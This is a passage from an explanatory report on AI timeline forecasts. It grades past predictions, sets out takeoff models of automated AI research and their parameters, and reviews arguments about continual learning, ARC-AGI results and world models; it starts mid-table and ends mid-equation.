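| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI outperforms radiologists within five years | Too early |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | AI translates as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 | About right |
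| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | AI writes a high-school essay by 2026 | Too late: ChatGPT could in 2022 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | AI drives a truck by 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Too early: still far fewer |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | AI writes simple Python code by about 2027 | Too late: 2023 or 2024 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | Too late: 2026 |
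| About January 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | About right: 40.7% |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Too early |
| August 2025 | Benjamin Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Too low: 94% by September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) at the end of 2030 | Too low: 33% within weeks |
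| Spring 2026 | LEAP, all three groups | 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 | Too low: 3.1 hours by May |

Some of these outcomes depend on how strictly one reads the forecast. Hinton said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's claim was about performance, and hospitals might have kept hiring radiologists even if he had been right. A better reason to count it as a miss is that no system in 2021 could do everything a radiologist does.

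The self-driving forecasts were less ambiguous than Amodei's forecast about code. Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could try the cars, and Musk promised a million robotaxis "next year for sure". Amodei expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" by September 2025, but didn't say whose code he meant. Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub in February 2026, and other AI tools can't plausibly have written enough to bring the total to 90%.

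The Ledger also lists a hit, a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard that year. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but neither had predicted it would happen.

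LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* notes that GPT-5.2 reached the score experts had forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. Todd reports that the best score was 53% by the end of 2025, so the forecast was much too low even if one or two problems were solved by luck.

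The public expected time horizons at 80% success to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, while the experts expected 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, reached 3 hours 6 minutes. METR published that result on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Todd counts the expected three hours as reached in April. The result passed only the public's forecast, but the other two were only about 18 and 24 minutes higher, and more than seven months of the year remained.

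The panel's longer-term forecast was probably wrong too. Experts gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028, and the public by 2037. METR's latest results suggest that the best models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. If the tasks they complete with 80% success are still a fifth to a quarter as long, models can already handle tasks of 8 to 10 hours at that rate, several years ahead of the experts' date.

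On famous mathematics problems, LEAP experts came closer than the researchers surveyed in December 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, a quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted major AI breakthroughs in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

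### Whether most forecasters were too slow

Todd compared forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

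By contrast, four of the Ledger's five settled forecasts failed, all because they predicted events too early. The two records mostly cover different questions. The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and cautious predictions rarely make headlines. Todd's list mostly covers test scores, mathematics and revenue, where progress has been fastest. Neither is a representative sample of AI forecasts.

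Todd's misses are also less independent than they look. The pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it not to last would have made forecasts that were too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons. Several misses with the same cause are much weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses.

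Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted AI test scores well. In the survey of 421 people, the median forecasts for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, were almost exact. The forecasts for computer use and cybersecurity were too low, and the one for repairing software was too high (88%, against an actual 80.9%). Respondents badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

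Past forecasts have erred in different directions on different subjects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' dates "just right" overall, although AI could write essays earlier than they had predicted and still couldn't fold laundry.

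Even forecasts of very fast progress have sometimes underestimated revenue. The AI 2027 scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, on a wider set of measures, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

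Todd's finding therefore holds for test scores, mathematics and revenue since early 2025, but not for AI forecasts in general. He notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Jason Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Yet the report is unusually honest about its record. It graded its ten previous predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

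### From test scores to full human parity

If forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests, that doesn't necessarily mean they have also underestimated how soon it will reach full human parity. In the survey of 421 people, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy on tests therefore didn't show which group was right about HLMI.

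People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about how much a high score shows about real work than about how fast scores will rise. An unexpectedly high score on FrontierMath should make both expect faster progress in mathematics, but Erdil can leave his date for AGI almost unchanged without contradicting himself.

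Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so a rough adjustment to the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI depends heavily on which error is used. In August 2025, Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a little over five years away. They reached 94% in 13 months, about a fifth of that time. If the experts' wait shrank by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2031. Brin expected self-driving cars in five years, and they took eight. Stretching the experts' wait by that factor would move the date to about 2064, and nothing in the forecasting record shows which factor is right.

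The forecasting errors on revenue are more relevant than those on tests to whether AI can match humans at all work, because customers pay for work they find useful. But revenue can grow quickly while AI does only parts of jobs. For physical work, the closest precedent is the self-driving forecasts, which all predicted progress too early.

Some of LEAP's open forecasts will test progress towards parity more directly. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. That requires the share to double every year for six years. The public expects 12%. Experts also expect white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. Large errors on these forecasts would be much better evidence that experts are misjudging when AI will match humans at all work than another surprise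 on a mathematics test would be.

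## Mathematical models of when work could be automated

Most members of a forecasting panel give a date without showing how they reached it. The assumptions in a mathematical model are explicit, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how far the date moves. Many of these assumptions are still guesses, so the date is no more reliable than they are.

### Comparisons with the brain

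The first models compared computers with the human brain. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead asked how much computation it would take to train a machine as capable as a brain, and when somebody could afford it.

Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Growing up takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, so a person learns adult skills with about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she put the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. She then projected three trends forward until

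spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency = computation required

The left side is effective compute. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The two extremes differ by a factor of 10^17. Even if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, going from the lowest to the highest would take almost 16 years. The lowest figure already looks too low, because GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computation as a human upbringing, yet GPT-4 could not do most adults' jobs.

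In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI able to speed up AI research might be enough. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, she wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) within a year. That naive extrapolation isn't comparable with her earlier medians, but her view has clearly moved a long way.

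### The research feedback loop

In Cotra's 2020 model, algorithms improve along a fixed trend. Newer models include a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research on AI and so produces still better AI. The loop might speed up, or it might fade because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Modellers usually describe this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

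dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Software efficiency, S, is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation. Its proportional growth rate is R/S^β, where R is research effort and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays constant, growth slows as S rises.

Suppose AI does all the research and R is proportional to S^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if m is larger than β and slower if it is smaller.

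If m exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 39 months. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process.

If β exceeds m by 0.25 instead, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. The first four take 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, and the first ten take 26 years in total.

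Forecasters have proposed both ratios. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives roughly 0.7 for the model behind the AI 2027 scenario of April 2025, and a median of 1.2 for the same group's model eight months later. The group counts doublings of the research speed-up, not of efficiency, and the second figure leaves out growth in computing power. The change came mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI gets better at judging which research to do. The group was very unsure of this estimate, and doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations.

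### Waiting for experiments

Research effort also depends on chips. A researcher with a new training method has to train models to find out whether it works, and a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for the same computers.

If experiments take up a third of a project's time and cannot run any faster, making the researchers ten times as fast speeds up the project 2.5 times, and no amount of extra research labour could speed it up more than threefold. Other modellers think that researchers with more time would choose better or smaller experiments. In the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, where progress depends on labour^0.55, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress and a hundred times the labour gives 12.6 times. The two views lead to fairly similar predictions for small speed-ups but very different ones for large speed-ups, so it is hard to tell which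 is right from the modest speed-ups seen so far.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that Anthropic's progress counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, because it roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. But the doubling doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He adds that some better algorithms may appear only in larger training runs, in which case research would slow whenever those runs stopped growing.

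In his first version, published six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the evidence "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. The later wording is fairer, because METR's finding was about the compute used to train models, and Anthropic may have bought much more compute for experiments.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known model of the loop is the AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027. The model has three stages.

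The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the group extends METR's time horizon trend to the length it guesses such an AI would need. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

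In the next stage, AI improves at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. It goes quickly if automated coding speeds up research a lot, or if AI already has good taste when coding is automated.

In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The group tracks when this AI becomes a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and later a superintelligence. The whole stage takes months in some simulations, while in others self-improvement slows and further progress has to wait for more chips.

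The authors adjust the model's results by judgment, and their dates have moved in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
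| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought a later date was more likely than not. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers could think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 more because the model changed than because of events. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in chips and staff, the need for experiments, and revised settings, mostly for time horizons, each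 added about a year.

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, citing faster growth in time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. They measured the change from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland, slightly earlier than the dates in the table.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

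### How a doubling became a 1.7-fold speed-up

The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo's median had been 2031 in December 2025. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They converted its two estimates, a doubled pace and a share of perhaps 80% for AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Dividing the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives that figure:

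2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Other causes then account for a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. Crediting AI with 80% of the added speed instead would make its factor 1.8, so the choice of method changes the result only slightly.

The inputs matter much more. METR's range for the overall factor, 1.3 to 3, would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.4. If AI caused only 44% of a doubling, as Tadepalli's formula suggests, its part would be about 1.4.

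Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is reasonable if the model was right and an unlikely outcome happened. But such a large miss also suggests the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. The group looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

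They also tried several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if the data came from independent sources.

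### One parameter, 21 years

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. It has 33 parameters. In February 2026 he published one with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation adds people and chips to the one from Jones:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

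L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, researchers concentrate on the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done, before accounting for diminishing returns. The share f follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% without reaching it.

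Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. He also assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. With the middle of his range for how readily AI's improvements lead to automation, the odds that AI can do a given task rise about 2.5-fold a year. By this rough calculation, f would rise from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% in the second half of 2031. Kwa's median is later, in 2032. His model also has compute growth slowing after 2029 and ideas getting harder to find, which automation partly offsets.

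Kwa's model leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, complete automation and superhuman research taste, all of which could make the date earlier. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. That is a strong claim to base on a model he built in about 15 hours, with parameter values he calls educated guesses. He also cannot test the model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

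He found that changing a single parameter in the older model moved its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

If coding automation is ten doublings away and each doubling takes four months, the wait is 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 26 months. If each takes 10% more, it is 64 months. Nobody can measure this rate of change well from a few years of noisy data.

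Nobody knows how many doublings are needed, either. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires from three years to one, at 80% success. Lifland's requirement in the December model was about 125 years. The two differ by about seven doublings, which would take about 28 months at four months each.

The AI Futures Project prefers a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. In a discussion on the project's blog, a physicist objected that any real system has a finite horizon, and that a horizon of ten years, which ordinary exponential growth could reach, would already exceed what most programmers do in a career. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which AI starts a task ahead of people but improves its work more slowly than they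 do, so they overtake it if the task is long enough. Once AI also improves its work faster, people never overtake it, however long the task.

Both arguments are about very long tasks that no one has tested. Whether growth is purely exponential matters less if the recent pace continues. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that purely exponential growth would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 if horizons kept doubling about every four months.

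If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whether it starts at a minute or a week. In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic, titotal, attacked the AI 2027 model, partly for using such accelerating curves. AI Futures Project admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

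By August 2026 the group agreed that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and expected the amount above 1 to double every five months until uplift reached 20. That amount would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, it would reach 20 only a year later, in about May 2029.

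That is much less sensitive than the time horizon method, and a third method based on revenue gave a similar date. But the doubling time came largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff judged their own speed, and people are bad at this. The AI Futures Project also admits that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views.

### Earlier automation or runaway progress

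Davidson separates two conclusions that people often draw together from METR's report. He sees strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more chips.

Suppose AI fully automates AI research at the end of 2027 and efficiency then takes a year to double. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, efficiency rises a thousandfold by early 2031. If each takes 1.2 times as long, that happens around the end of 2053. Someone could therefore predict the date of automation correctly and still be wrong by more than two decades about when the thousandfold gain arrives. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster in either case.

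He divides the loop into three links. Better AI has added much more research labour than he expected, extra labour has raised total research effort slightly more, and extra effort has produced slightly more progress. He argues that if AI didn't cause the recent speed-up, progress must have become easier to make, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, relies on that exception. He expects extra compute for experiments to explain about as much of Anthropic's speed-up as help from AI does.

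Tadepalli also thinks the reported gains in labour are implausible. In a common model of research, making each researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because large teams work less efficiently. If AI made its researchers that much faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

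The comparison probably understates the total gain, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. Asking people to make this comparison is still better than asking how many times faster they feel, because they have to weigh AI against something whose value they know.

Tadepalli objects mainly to the last step of the November forecast, from an AI that can do AI research to one that can do all expert mental work. METR's report contains no evidence on that step. Data from other fields may be slow to collect, however good the AI researcher is. The AI Futures Project itself describes its conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough. The 35% to 65% chance for all white-collar work therefore has much weaker support than the forecast for AI research.

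Mowshowitz (2026) takes the acceleration seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people who ignored public signs of faster progress for months now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

### Models of the whole economy

Economic models add a feedback loop through investment. In GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, AI automates some tasks and output rises. Investors put part of the extra output into chips and research, which lets AI automate more tasks. With its median settings, GATE gives AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, which also includes automated research on chips, first gave 2040, but it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms.

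As in a single job, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much total output can grow. Suppose half of all work is physical, AI does the other half for almost nothing, and no kind of work can substitute for another. If all office workers retrained for physical jobs, twice as many people would be doing those jobs, so total output could at most double. If AI and robots did 99% of all work, output could rise a hundredfold.

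The simplest economic method extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in December 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031; at threefold growth, it would do so around autumn 2033. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

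### Which models include physical work

| Model | What it dates | Central date | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 (history) | AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2050 | Not modelled separately |
| Full Takeoff Model, original settings (history) | AGI | 2040 | No |
| GATE, 2025 | AGI | 2034 | Included in principle, but without robots |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI doing 99% of AI research | 2032 | No |
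| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No |

GATE comes closest to addressing whether AI could do all human work, because its tasks cover the whole economy. But its AI workers need only computing power, not robot bodies. A TED-AI could design a better robot hand, but the definition doesn't require it to operate one.

The AI Futures Model also leaves out automated chip research and the production of hardware. Halstead and Lifland correct for this by hand. In August, Halstead randomly assigned each simulation a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, on the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Lifland shortened that period in his forecast, partly because AI might speed up hardware production.

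Neither adjustment gives a date for automating physical work. That date depends heavily on how fast robot production grows. A model of full parity would need to estimate how much a Superhuman AI Researcher could raise that growth rate, but none of these models includes robot production.

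## Arguments over whether present methods can reach the full human range

People who agree on test scores and forecasts of computing power can still expect different outcomes in the 2030s, because they disagree about how far current methods can go. Critics make four main arguments that pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will not produce AI as capable as people at everything. Other critics argue that firms will take decades to use AI well, whatever laboratories achieve.

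### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use for months and then become good at the job. A model's weights, the connection strengths in its network, normally stop changing when training ends. After a year at a firm, the model knows only what it started with and whatever notes it can look up. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, considers this a huge bottleneck. His argument for continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after a model's release, is roughly this:

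1. Doing a whole job as well as a person requires learning things that only that workplace can teach.
2. Notes and long inputs can't replace learning that changes the weights.
3. Current ways of changing the weights need far more examples than one workplace provides.
4. Current methods therefore can't produce AI that does whole jobs as well as people.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each plays once, then passes the instrument and some written advice to the next. He doubts any of them would ever play well. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further in September 2025, telling Patel that large language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

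AI companies reply that a model's weights may not need to change. If six months of experience fitted into its input, the model could consult all of that experience while working. The newsletter Interconnects called the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and predicted AI that seems to adapt quickly by about 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

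Memory is one obstacle to using longer inputs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token of input. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so one worker's 40-hour week of video would take nearly 13 terabytes. Text takes far less, and newer designs compress this memory, but the amount needed still grows with every day on the job.

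Knowledge of a workplace clearly matters, since METR's outside contractors took far longer than its own staff to fix its software. The claim that weights can't absorb such knowledge is less secure, because researchers already have a promising method, called on-policy self-distillation. Suppose an agent has worked at a firm for a week, and c is everything in its input by the end. The model then attempts similar tasks without c, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce

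loss = Σₜ D(pₜ without c, pₜ with c)

pₜ is the set of probabilities the model gives each possible next token at step t, and D measures how far apart the two sets are. If the firm always quotes prices before tax, the model might give the word "before" a 95% chance with c and 10% without it. Training raises the 10% toward 95%, until the model acts as if it remembered the week. The model gets feedback on every token instead of one mark at the end, and nobody has to grade the work. But the method can pass on only what the model worked out during the week, including its mistakes.

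When Patel wrote about this method in 2026, he had not yet seen AI products that learned different things for different users, but he was more optimistic than he had been a year earlier. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as people by 2032, according to a summary of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. The 2026 essay describes how an early version might work at the end of 2027, when an agent could spend a week on a project and keep what it had learned if the user approved.

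Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also makes a weaker argument, asking why companies would train models in skills one by one, such as using Excel, if a human-like learner were close. But those skills bring in revenue now, so a company might train them even if it expected such a learner within two years.

### Adapting to unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, separates skill from intelligence. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He argues that enough practice can make a system skilled at any known task, but that people also handle tasks nobody has practised. If current methods produce only practised skill, systems built with them will fail at those tasks.

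A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original test, consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids and one new grid. The solver has to work out what changed within each pair and make the same change to the new grid. For example, a closed green loop might turn yellow inside in one pair, while a loop with a gap stays empty in another. If the new grid has five loops and two have gaps, the solver should fill the other three. Most people find such puzzles easy, and factual knowledge doesn't help.

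ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols, and players must discover the controls and the goal without instructions. Its score also reflects how many actions a player needs compared with people.

| Version | First scores | People | Top score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020, history) | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 98.5% |
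| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 0% (GPT-4.5, 2025, history) | At least two testers solved every task | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) | Testers could solve every game | 100% |

The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the top scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-4o had reached only 5% on ARC-AGI-1 by 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024).

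ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for AI models for only about five months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 1% and often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions in September.

Astra scored 99.9% when run with OpenAI's software instead of the standard software. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's keeps it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software even at the lowest reasoning setting. People don't forget their thoughts between moves, so the score with OpenAI's software is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with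 people, while the score with the standard software is fairer for comparing it with Sol. The 100% in the table, for GPT-6.2, probably also comes from a run with OpenAI's software.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. A model can now learn some unfamiliar things faster than people do within a single session, so the lack of lasting memory looks like the larger gap.

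Some of the gain may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on that test in July but only tied with two other models on a private set of puzzle games.

Chollet's predictions have a mixed record. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* describes him as sceptical that scaling up language models would ever solve ARC. He was right about models that answer immediately, which still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But reasoning models, which are language models with further training, succeeded. In April he said that fast gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas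 acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that when those gains came, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

### A model of the physical world

A plumber who is about to loosen a joint expects water to run out and fetches a bucket. Planning like this requires a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world for an AI to learn such a model from it. He also thinks that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. If he is right on both points, more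 training of the current kind will not produce an AI that can do a plumber's job.

LeCun supports this by comparing how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly 2 megabytes a second the optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. However, children born blind also learn how objects behave, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

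His alternative is to predict a summary of what comes next instead of the picture itself. Training reduces

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

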